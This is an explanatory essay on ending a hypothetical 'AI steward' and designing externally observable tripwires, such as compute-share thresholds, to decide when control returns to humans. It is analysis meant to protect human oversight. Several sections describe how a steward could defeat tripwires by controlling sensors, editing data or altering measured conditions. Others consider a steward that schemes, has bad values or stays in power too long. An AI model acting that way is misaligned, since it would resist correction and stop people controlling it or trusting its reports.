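# Externally observable tripwires for ending AI stewardship when the AI controls the monitoring

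## AI stewardship and the problem of ending it

AI stewardship is the idea that humanity might temporarily put an artificial intelligence, the steward, in charge of its largest decisions to get through a period when technology has made catastrophe too easy. The steward would have authority over civilisation-wide matters, such as which research may go ahead and who may own which equipment, but only for a limited purpose and, in principle, for a limited time. The return of decision-making from the steward to humans is called the handback. No such steward exists. The idea appears in philosophy papers, essays and scenarios, which mostly focus more on how a steward would start work than on how it would stop. Stopping is difficult because people outside the steward would need to be able to tell, from things they can measure for themselves, when the stewardship should end.

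### Why anyone would want a steward

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that the danger could be large enough to justify drastic measures. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed blessings and moderate harms). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

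Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to build. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his thought experiment, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would discover the method themselves, and confiscating the world's glass and metal would be nearly impossible. Before long, hundreds of people would each destroy a city out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would do such things even if they would suffer greatly for it.

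Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly today's world, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something highly illegal, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake, and human motives vary enough to include the apocalyptic residual. "Devastation" means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

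Besides small groups with terrible weapons, Bostrom considers other routes to that outcome, such as technologies that reward a state for striking first and technologies with a hidden risk of accident. The small-group case leads towards a steward because milder remedies do so little for it. Stopping all research is unrealistic, and making people less destructive barely helps. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how few destructive people it would take for a given black ball to cause that outcome. That leaves policing that catches nearly everyone before they act, together with global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

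Bostrom sketches such policing in a vignette called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies the wearer's activity in real time and sends suspicious footage to a human officer, who decides whether to ask questions or send a drone. At about $140 per person per year, watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Bostrom does not propose an AI ruler or judge whether such surveillance would be desirable overall. But if the software also made the decisions of the officer and the officer's superiors, the system would be close to an AI steward.

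Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this sense, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is not. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is pushing the world towards anything like easily made nuclear weapons, and warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. If Hanson is right, there may be no dangerous period for a steward to guide people through.

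Bostrom's paper is most useful on the question of endings in a short passage about how vulnerabilities close. In its scenario where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the danger ends when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when technological regress leaves nobody able to build the bombs. Otherwise, the world stays vulnerable permanently. People who set up a temporary stewardship are therefore betting that protection will arrive, and they cannot know in advance whether it will.

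### A nanny with a leaving date

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had described a machine for this job eight years earlier. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) imagines an AI "somewhat above the human level", about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It is connected to powerful worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world. It also controls a massive force of robots and is linked to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings.

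The AI's goals are preprogrammed, and it has a strong inhibition against modifying them or rapidly changing its own intelligence. Some of the goals are benevolent, such as helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Another is to prevent the development of any technology that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals. Humans keep some control over it in two ways. It is strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and it must listen with an open mind to thoughtful people who suspect that it is misinterpreting its goals. Goertzel admits that the AI could also misinterpret the instruction to listen.

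The case for building an AI Nanny rests on five premises. The first four are that nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology; that this advance lets individuals and groups do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources; that humans will be less and less able to monitor it all; and that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably launch a benign "Singularity", the runaway growth of machine intelligence that Goertzel ultimately hopes for. The fifth is that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable, which is a value judgement and the reason the Nanny must eventually leave.

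Goertzel's proposal includes a succession, in the terms used above, but no handback to humans. The Nanny has at most 200 years in power before it must give way to an AI smarter than itself, and humans spend the intervening time working out what kind of Singularity they want.

Goertzel says the 200-year term is somewhat arbitrary and was chosen for convenience. If researchers solve the hard problems after 20 years, everyone waits another 180, which Goertzel thinks is acceptable as long as life under the Nanny is good. If the problems are still unsolved when the term ends, people could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a "more sophisticated condition for ceding control", but Goertzel does not suggest what that condition might be. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

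A fixed date arrives whether or not the danger has passed. *Nanny AI*, a wiki article on the proposal by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, says that such an AI could instead hold back the Singularity until certain conditions are met, or forever. Conditions seem the sensible choice, but somebody has to determine that they have been met, and in Goertzel's scenario only the Nanny can see the whole planet.

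An AI trustworthy enough to be taken at its word might avoid the difficulty, but it could be hard to build. According to TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably keeps human-friendly goals. If so, building a Nanny saves little work. Goertzel replies that keeping goals stable is much harder in a mind that radically rewrites itself, and that the Nanny does not rewrite itself.

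In the working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin agrees with the critics about superintelligent stewards and looks for a weaker one, such as an upload (a human mind copied into a computer) or an organisation of people equipped with narrow AI tools. An upload would at least have human values. But Turchin also lists as drawbacks that most humans would rather not be switched off after finishing a task and that humans tend to abuse power, so an upload's stewardship would be no easier to end.

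### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

More recent writers talk about "handoff" to AIs by companies and governments as well as by the whole world. The most useful distinction comes from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026), which separates trust handoff from decision handoff. In a trust handoff, an AI could ruin you if it chose to, and you rely on it not to. In a decision handoff, the AI makes the decisions, either openly or because the humans who formally approve them go along with whatever it recommends.

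People can hand off trust or decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a codebase, and would not notice if it planted security holes, has handed off trust. A programmer who presses a key to accept every suggestion has handed off decisions. On a large scale, handing off trust means that AIs could plausibly take over the world if they tried, and handing off decisions means that they in practice steer the course of society. Kokotajlo compares large-scale decision handoff to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

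Kokotajlo thinks trust handoff tends to come first, and decision handoff possibly much later. He finds the reverse order hard to imagine because it would require other AIs and human monitors vigilant enough to defeat any attempted takeover by the AIs that make all the important decisions. A steward of the kind Goertzel describes has received both handoffs. This complicates returning control to humans, because they could resume making the decisions while the AI still ran the robots and data centres. Humans would then govern for as long as the AI chose not to interfere.

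Some readers of the draft disliked the terms. One pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to the workforce. This reader suggested that it might be better to ask how much oversight and how many checks remain. That seems fair, and Kokotajlo agrees that both kinds of handoff are matters of degree. Another reader wondered whether one component of decision handoff deserves its own name, "epistemic handoff", since a president who makes every decision personally, but bases it on an AI's briefings and analyses, may in effect have handed off the decisions. The same problem could arise in ending stewardship, because humans could have a constitutional right to dismiss the steward and still rely on the steward's own reports when deciding whether to use it.

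Kokotajlo argues that people might accept such an arrangement mainly because the alternatives might be worse. Two powers in an arms race towards superintelligence, close to war, might judge that AIs would handle the crisis better than they could. They might also want AIs to enforce a treaty that neither side trusts the other's humans to keep. There are other ways to gain time. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast.

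In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually take over most high-stakes decisions permanently, because they could surpass humans in virtue, competence and speed. The essay sets demanding conditions for this handoff, including strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming and a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. It sets no conditions for returning control to humans, since on this view that would be a loss. The case for a temporary AI steward requires only that an AI be better than humans at preventing catastrophe during a dangerous period, so it also needs an explanation of how anyone would know that the period is over.

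### Who decides that it is over

An AI steward might hand power back voluntarily for several reasons. It might conclude that giving it power was a mistake by human standards, because too few people had agreed to it or because people had overestimated the outside danger. It might finish a deliberately short list of tasks, such as dealing with a rogue superintelligence and preventing coups, and stop before starting anything more ambitious. It might find that it could not continue without becoming more capable or entering unfamiliar situations, and that it could not make itself trustworthy under those conditions. More oddly, it might have bad values and know it, but be honest enough on this one point to step down. It might also notice bad values spreading among AIs and hand back power before it acquires them.

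In each of these cases, the AI itself decides when its stewardship should end, hands back control, and informs the humans. That may be good enough if the steward is honest and accurate. But a dishonest steward has no reason to reach that decision, and an honest one can be wrong. Even a well-intentioned steward could stay too long, since one that sincerely fears missing a catastrophe could always find reasons to stay another decade.

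So the steward judges whether its own stewardship should end. It is also the best-informed party, since it runs the surveillance network and humans see only what it passes on. Even if it accurately reported that all was calm, humans would not know whether the calm depended on the steward's presence and would end when it left.

This is why people look for a signal that does not pass through the steward. Such a signal could replace the steward's word on only some of the points above. Outsiders might in principle measure something that bears on whether the danger has shrunk, but they cannot determine whether the AI has bad values by counting chips or laboratories.

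An indicator is a measurable quantity that people take as evidence that the danger justifying stewardship has passed. A termination tripwire combines an indicator with a threshold fixed in advance and a rule that stewardship ends when the indicator crosses it. In Bostrom's world of easy nuclear weapons, for example, the steward's authority might lapse once the cost of shielding a city from a blast falls below a sum agreed before the steward took office. A tripwire is externally observable if people can measure the indicator without relying on the steward for instruments, data or analysis.

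Three candidates for the indicator stand out. The first is the distribution of computing power, because a group would need a great many chips to build a dangerous rival AI. The second is the amount of DNA that laboratories and suppliers synthesise, because made-to-order DNA is a possible starting point for an engineered pathogen. The third is the number of people or groups that could carry out an attack on the scale that Bostrom fears.

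An AI steward could defeat any tripwire in three ways. It could use its control of the sensors to determine what they detect. It could edit the data before people see it. Or it could change the conditions being measured, so that an accurate reading no longer means what it did when people chose the threshold.

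## What a tripwire for ending stewardship has to measure

AI governance already uses tripwires to add safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a tripwire is a dangerous capability, such as giving people expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer whose model has it needs to add safeguards. If that tripwire goes off by mistake, the developer takes some unnecessary precautions. A tripwire for ending stewardship removes a safeguard, so triggering it by mistake exposes everyone to the danger the steward was there to prevent.

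A complete termination tripwire has an indicator, a threshold, a rule and a default rule. The default rule determines whether stewardship ends or continues when the reading is missing, disputed or unclear. For example, if the indicator is the cost of shielding a city from a nuclear blast, the rule might end the steward's authority once that cost has stayed below an agreed threshold for two years. Drafters could easily forget the default rule, and whoever benefits from the default has a reason to keep the readings unclear.

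### What makes a good indicator

An externally observable indicator may still be neither independent of the steward nor valid. It is independent if the steward's actions do not change the quantity being measured, and valid if it rises and falls with the danger. People can easily confuse these three properties, because having taken a measurement themselves seems like a reason to believe whatever it appears to imply.

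The number of cities that terrorists have destroyed is externally observable, because anyone can count them even if the steward falsifies its records. But the number is not independent of the steward, whose police prevent such attacks, so a count of zero is weak evidence of how many people would attack without the police. The number of sunspots is also observable, and no steward could alter it, but it has nothing to do with the danger of such attacks.

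An indicator can also lose its validity once somebody starts to control it. Heart-attack survivors who had more than ten premature heartbeats an hour had four times the usual rate of sudden death, so doctors hoped that drugs to suppress the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, described in trial-design guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, tested this. It included only patients whose premature beats had fallen by at least 70 per cent on the drugs, and gave some of them the drugs and others a placebo. The drugs more than doubled mortality, probably because they disturbed the heart's rhythm in another way. In patients on the drugs, a low count mostly showed that the drugs suppressed premature beats. A steward that lowered an indicator could accidentally break its link with the danger in the same way, and a steward that wanted to mislead people could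 do it deliberately.

### Safe or suppressed

If people want to end stewardship once it is safe, the tripwire has to measure risk after handback, which is the chance of catastrophe if the steward gave up power now. Low risk under stewardship is not a reason to end it, since it may only show that the steward is working well. But people have to decide while the steward is still in power, so every reading they can use comes from a world it rules. The steward's job is to suppress the events people would most like to count, such as attacks, plots and laboratory escapes. Seeing few such events could therefore mean either that the threat has gone or that the steward is holding it down.

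The step about suppression is the weakest, because some quantities depend much less on the steward's presence. If any city can buy a working blast shield that the steward does not operate, the shield will still work the day after the steward leaves. The price of shields is therefore better evidence about risk after handback than the number of explosions.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether a patient can do without treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimated the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia, so that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave people with asthma low scores, but they had done well because hospitals had often given them intensive care. Sending them home would have taken that care away. The model had estimated risk "under current care", while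 the decision depended on the risk without it.

*Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) defines a statistical quantity close to the missing one, the "hypothetical untreated risk", which is the risk in an imagined world where the treatment does not exist. The relevant risk for a handback is slightly different, because the world will have just lost its steward rather than never had one. People may have built defences during the stewardship, or forgotten how to manage without help.

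Americans have argued publicly over the same point in voting law. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a record of racial discrimination to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing their election rules. Black voter registration in Alabama rose from 19.3 per cent in 1965 to 72.9 per cent in 2004, within one percentage point of the white rate. The Attorney General objected to 14.2 per cent of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance and 0.16 per cent in the decade before Congress renewed the Act in 2006. In *Shelby County v. Holder*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, ruling that it no longer reflected current conditions. The majority accepted that the improvements were largely due to the Act.

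In her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that preclearance was itself one of the current conditions. She wrote that abandoning it while it was working was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm "because you are not getting wet".

Ginsburg seems right about the logic, but the same reply could defend any successful protection for ever. The majority fairly noted that Congress had first passed these measures for five years and had now renewed them for another 25. The Act did let a local government leave the scheme, or "bail out", if for ten years it had, among other things, used no forbidden voting test, received no refusal and lost no discrimination suit. But its officials knew during those years that Washington was checking.

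### Fifty quiet years

Suppose a steward has ruled for 50 years without a catastrophe. If the annual risk were a constant p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)^50. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 5.8 per cent, so with 95 per cent confidence people can rule out any higher annual risk. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound at about 3/n after n trials without an event. Here, 3/50 gives 6 per cent a year.

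Medical researchers apply the rule to side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, finding no cases does not show that a drug is harmless, and readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a more flexible formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99 per cent, the bound for 50 quiet years rises to 8.8 per cent.

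*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, so the true risk under the steward may be far below the 6 per cent bound. But waiting lowers the bound slowly, and it takes 300 years to reach 1 per cent. After Goertzel's full 200-year term, the bound would still be 1.5 per cent, and an annual risk of that size would give about a 78 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the following century.

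The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. It may not, since the forum post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that things might move far faster once AIs are in charge. The record from the early decades might then be weak evidence about the risk in later ones.

More seriously, the 6 per cent is a bound on risk under stewardship. If the steward stops 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise cause a catastrophe, a record consistent with 0.06 catastrophes a year under stewardship is consistent with six a year without it. The same record is also consistent with nobody trying to cause one. To estimate the risk without the steward, people would have to know what share of attempts it stops, and the steward is the main source for that figure.

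Counting foiled attempts would provide more data than counting catastrophes, but a low count would still be ambiguous. When the objection rate under the Voting Rights Act fell to 0.16 per cent, officials might have lost interest in discriminatory rules, or they might have stopped submitting rules they expected Washington to refuse. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a lower court had counted this deterrent effect as evidence for keeping preclearance. A steward could also deter people, and the better it was at catching plotters, the fewer plots there would be to count.

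### Handing back a piece at a time

People could test whether stewardship is still needed through a staged handback. They would take back decisions in one region or one domain, such as medical research, while the steward kept the rest. If trouble returned, the steward would resume control. This would produce the first readings from a place without a steward.

Medical researchers do this in randomised withdrawal trials. They take patients who seem to be doing well on a drug and switch some of them, chosen at random, to a placebo. In the FDA's example, a trial of nifedipine for a form of angina, 5 of the 15 patients on placebo had to leave early, compared with none of the 13 who stayed on the drug. Patients can leave as soon as their condition returns at a specified severity, which limits the harm. *Estimands for Randomized Discontinuation Designs in Oncology* (2025) describes a version used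 in cancer research in which neither patients nor doctors know who has switched to the placebo. That blinding would not be possible for the inhabitants of a region, who would know whether an AI still ruled them.

The random choice matters because comparing regions with and without a steward could otherwise mislead. If the steward left the calmest regions first, handback would look safer than it would be elsewhere. A similar problem arises in a New Zealand model of heart disease that van Geloven and colleagues discuss, which researchers built from the records of over 400,000 people. For a certain woman who smokes, the model puts the five-year risk at 11 per cent if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 8 per cent if she doesn't. The drugs are probably not harming her. People who take them tend to have had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk.

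In some cases, only withdrawing support reliably shows whether it is still needed. *Predictors of virological outcomes after analytical interruption of antiretroviral therapy* reports that no validated biological marker can predict which people with HIV will control the virus after they stop treatment. Researchers therefore have to interrupt treatment and compare the results with a placebo group.

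The SMART trial of HIV treatment came close to testing a termination tripwire. One group of patients stopped treatment when their count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that HIV destroys, was above 350 per cubic millimetre, and restarted when it fell below 250. *Clinical Progression Rates by CD4 Cell Category* explains that the researchers chose these thresholds to leave a safety margin above 200, the level at which guidelines recommended starting treatment. These patients still died or developed an opportunistic disease at 2.6 times the rate of patients on continuous treatment. Differences in their latest CD4 counts and virus levels explained only part of the gap, and a safety margin does little against a danger that the indicator does not measure.

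Withdrawal also has to be safe enough to try. For a closely related trial design, the FDA rules out withdrawing a treatment when this would endanger the patient. Withdrawal can also harm people outside the trial. Eyal and Deeks (2019) point out in *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* that interrupting HIV treatment puts participants' sexual partners in serious danger.

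A staged handback therefore suits dangers that stay local, can be detected quickly and leave the steward time to return. Flood control and ordinary policing might qualify. An engineered pandemic would not, because a pathogen that escaped from the region without a steward could kill people everywhere. A rogue superintelligence might leave no one able to bring the steward back.

For global dangers, even a successful trial would prove little. The steward would still be watching chip factories, DNA suppliers and would-be attackers in the rest of the world, so the region would keep much of its protection. Attackers could also wait for the trial to end. Handing back a tenth of the world for ten years would provide only about one world-year of evidence, and a year without a catastrophe is consistent with almost any level of risk.

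### What happened when the world stopped a vaccine

The withdrawal of a polio vaccine in 2016 gives some idea of how a global handback might go. Over two weeks in April, 155 countries and territories stopped using the component of the oral vaccine that protects against type 2 poliovirus. The vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which can regain its strength and spread where few people are immune. Wild type 2 virus had not been detected since 1999, so the type 2 component seemed to be doing more harm than good. Health officials had set triggers and readiness criteria in advance, and early evaluations concluded that countries had largely met them. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* explains that a gradual withdrawal looked dangerous because a country that kept using the old vaccine could export its virus to neighbours that were becoming more vulnerable.

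Eight years later, Molodecky and Sutter (2024) concluded in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* that the switch had failed. Vaccine-derived type 2 virus had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with 318 recorded cases in the six years or so before the switch. Responding to outbreaks had cost over $1.8 billion.

The first two years looked promising because immunity from earlier vaccination kept cases low. Cases then jumped from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth, by which time most young children had no protection against infection with type 2. A world that had just ended stewardship might have a similar grace period, because the people the steward had arrested would still be in prison and the equipment it had confiscated would still be unavailable.

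Forecasts had pointed towards zero outbreaks after four years, but *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (Alleman, Jorba and colleagues, 2020) noted that those forecasts assumed health workers would quickly control any that occurred. Molodecky and Sutter blame the switch's failure mainly on the inability to control outbreaks quickly. Pakistan and Afghanistan, which were still fighting wild polio, had kept their capacity to respond and eventually stopped their outbreaks. Nigeria's capacity had declined after it eliminated the wild virus. A tripwire for ending stewardship therefore has to measure human competence as well as the threat, and decades of leaving the work to an AI would probably erode that competence.

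Before the polio programme withdraws the remaining oral vaccine, Molodecky and Sutter want it to show that it can end persistent outbreaks within six months. They also suggest withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. That order is sensible for safety, but the early results will provide the least evidence about the highest-risk regions, which matter most.

### The cost of being wrong

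Stewardship can end while the danger remains, which is a false release, or continue after the danger has passed, which is a false retention. The polio case shows that both can hurt people. Before the switch, the oral vaccine directly caused around 200 to 400 cases of paralysis a year. Over eight years, that would have come to between 1,600 and 3,200 cases, not far below the toll of the failed switch. The switch could not have prevented all of them, though, because the replacement vaccine also contains live virus.

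The harms from the two errors are likely to differ more in severity with an AI steward. A false release could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, while a false retention deprives people of self-government and of any technology the steward forbids, and prolongs the risk that the steward will go wrong.

The harm from each kind of error should determine how sure people need to be that the danger has passed. Let R be the harm from a false release, K the harm from a false retention, and q the probability, given the indicator's reading, that the danger remains. The expected harm is q × R if stewardship ends and (1 − q) × K if it continues, so ending it is better when q is less than K/(R + K). People can accept a 9 per cent chance that the danger remains if a false release is ten times as bad as a false retention, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if it is a thousand times as bad.

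Molodecky and Sutter reason similarly about the next vaccine withdrawal. They demand a higher standard of readiness partly because another failure would do more harm: type 1 poliovirus paralyses about 1 in 200 of the people it infects, compared with 1 in 2,000 for type 2.

The losses R and K are both hard to estimate. R is smaller if humans could reinstate the steward in time. K looks small if it covers only the wait until the next review, but people who repeat that calculation every decade may keep the steward forever. K should therefore include the chance that waiting will leave people unable to end stewardship at all.

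The same approach shows that years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the danger has gone. Suppose that people initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger remains, and that if it does, the steward holds the risk of catastrophe to 0.1 per cent a year. Fifty years without a catastrophe are certain if the danger has gone and 95 per cent likely if it remains, so after fifty such years people should lower their estimate only from 50 per cent to 49 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take almost 7,000 quiet years. The evidence would be stronger if the steward were less effective, because a remaining danger would then be more likely to have caused a catastrophe.

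People need a reading that would be far more likely if the danger had gone than if the steward were suppressing it. To lower the probability that the danger remains from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent in one step, the reading would have to be a thousand times more likely. The existence of cheap, tested blast shields might come close to meeting that standard. Otherwise, people would have to combine several weaker indicators, which helps only if the steward's activities do not distort them all in the same way.

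### Triggers that miss the harm

Catastrophe bonds show what can go wrong even with a careful measurement. Investors earn interest on the bonds but lose some or all of their money if a specified event happens. Some of these bonds use a physical measurement or a count as the trigger, so nobody has to assess the damage or trust the party that wants to be paid. A tripwire for ending stewardship is supposed to have the same advantage.

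In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and $105 million of similar contracts called swaps to help poor countries pay for their response to outbreaks. The Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021) traces the scheme to the 2014 Ebola crisis, which had shown how hard it was to raise international money for such a response.

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out the trigger for a coronavirus. The trigger required at least 250 cases, 250 deaths in countries served by the World Bank's two lending arms, IDA and IBRD, and 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak. More than one country had to have at least 20 deaths, confirmed cases had to exceed 20 per cent of the total, and cases had to be growing exponentially. An independent company, AIR Worldwide, did the calculations from World Health Organization data.

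Artemis (2018) reported that the bonds could pay out for Ebola after 250 confirmed deaths if the disease had also spread to another country. According to GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo then killed 2,169 people without triggering a payment because too few people had died in any other country. The count was accurate, but the trigger measured international spread, and most of the harm was in one country.

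The bonds did pay out for COVID-19, but AIR Worldwide did not report that the outbreak had met all the criteria until 17 April 2020. Ten days later, the scheme allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries. The World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 0.62 per cent of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the criteria, which is a fair reply to the charge of lateness but not to the complaint about Ebola.

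A looser trigger would have cost more. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) reports that the class of bonds that paid out more readily carried a premium of 11.5 per cent. A trigger that requires several conditions all to be met tends to fire late or never, which suited the bonds' investors. An AI steward would likewise benefit from a trigger that never fired, so people should be wary of letting it help choose the conditions. A tripwire that required only one of several conditions would make a false release more likely.

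Congo did receive $61.4 million from the scheme for two Ebola outbreaks, through a separate cash fund whose steering body could approve payments case by case. People could similarly give a human committee the power to end stewardship before the indicator reaches the tripwire's threshold. The committee would need evidence beyond the steward's reports to make that judgement.

The pandemic bonds could use deaths as their measure because they only had to pay for the response to an outbreak that had already begun. People deciding whether to dismiss a steward have to act before a global catastrophe, so they have to look at who has the means to cause one.

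## Compute distribution as an indicator

Computing power, or compute, may be easier to count from outside than any other means of causing a catastrophe. Training an advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Few companies make these chips, and the largest data centres that house them are visible from space. If people created the steward to stop anyone from building a hostile or careless superintelligence, the distribution of chips is evidence about who could still build one. It is hardly evidence about Bostrom's destructive individuals, because they might not need chips.

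### Owning chips and using them

Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because a chip's performance on real work depends on the task.

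According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts the combined share of the five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

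These figures credit chips to their owners, who may not be the ones using them. OpenAI owns very little hardware, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, probably more than any other AI developer, mostly by renting from cloud companies. Chips may also be in a different country from their owner or user, because companies build data centres abroad.

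The relevant measure for a tripwire is control of the chips, meaning the power to decide what runs on them and to keep other people off them. This is awkward to apply to a steward, because one that can inspect and shut down any data centre on Earth arguably controls all the world's compute, however little it uses. A workable definition of the steward's share might cover the chips that run its own software, plus any it could take over without human consent.

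### One number, opposite meanings

A change in the concentration of compute can be good or bad news, depending on which danger people are measuring. If one holder has 80 per cent of the world's compute, nobody else may have enough chips to build a dangerous rival AI, but nobody else may have enough to resist the holder either. If a hundred holders have 1 per cent each, none can dominate the others, but any one of them might build a dangerous system.

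If the holder with 80 per cent is the steward, humans could take back the decisions and still, in Kokotajlo's terms, have handed off trust. Everyone else's low share of compute would also be a poor guide to risk after handback, because somebody has to take over the steward's chips. Giving them all to one government would create a new dominant power, while dividing them among a hundred laboratories may let each one start a dangerous project immediately. A tripwire based on compute therefore needs an agreed plan for what happens to the steward's hardware, because the distribution it measures will end when the stewardship does.

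### Two tripwires written out

Since the dangers pull in opposite directions, each needs its own tripwire. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| | Rival tripwire | Steward tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Largest share of world AI compute that any one holder other than the steward controls | Share of world AI compute that runs the steward's own software or that the steward could take over without human consent |
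| Threshold | 10 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Rule | Stewardship ends once the share has stayed below the threshold for two years | Stewardship ends within 90 days of the share rising above the threshold |
| Default rule | Stewardship continues | Stewardship ends |

The steward tripwire marks the point after which people might no longer be able to end stewardship. It is not really evidence that the danger has passed. Anyone who adopts it accepts some chance of a false release to avoid being stuck with the steward for good, so its default rule is the opposite of the other tripwire's. If outsiders can measure neither share, the two defaults conflict, because one keeps the steward in office and the other dismisses it. The drafters therefore also have to decide which takes precedence.

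The rival tripwire's threshold, ten per cent of the world's compute, is so high that a rival just under it could still be dangerous. At the end of 2025, that share was about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for any AI developer at the time. Half that amount is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

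A project's ability to build a dangerous system depends on how much compute it has, while its ability to resist one depends more on its share of the total. A better tripwire for rivals would therefore set its threshold as an absolute number of H100-equivalents, and would also count allies' compute together. If the steward has less than 30 per cent of all compute and nobody else has as much as 10 per cent, there must be at least eight other holders, and two or three of them could pool their chips.

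### Counting chips from outside

Outsiders can estimate compute from chip sales or from data centers. Sales give an estimate of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the group combines earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' research to estimate how many chips of each type manufacturers have delivered.

Dividing the total among owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia disclosed in early 2026 that its five biggest cloud and technology customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership uses analysts' estimates to split that share between the five companies, then checks the result against what each company has spent on equipment. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners for whom Epoch has no full breakdown.

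Tracking compute through buildings starts with finding the sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres gives the example of Madison County, Mississippi, where news reports had placed some Amazon facilities. Researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

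The cooling equipment can also be used to estimate how much power the computers use, because the electricity they consume turns into heat that the equipment must remove. Researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document.

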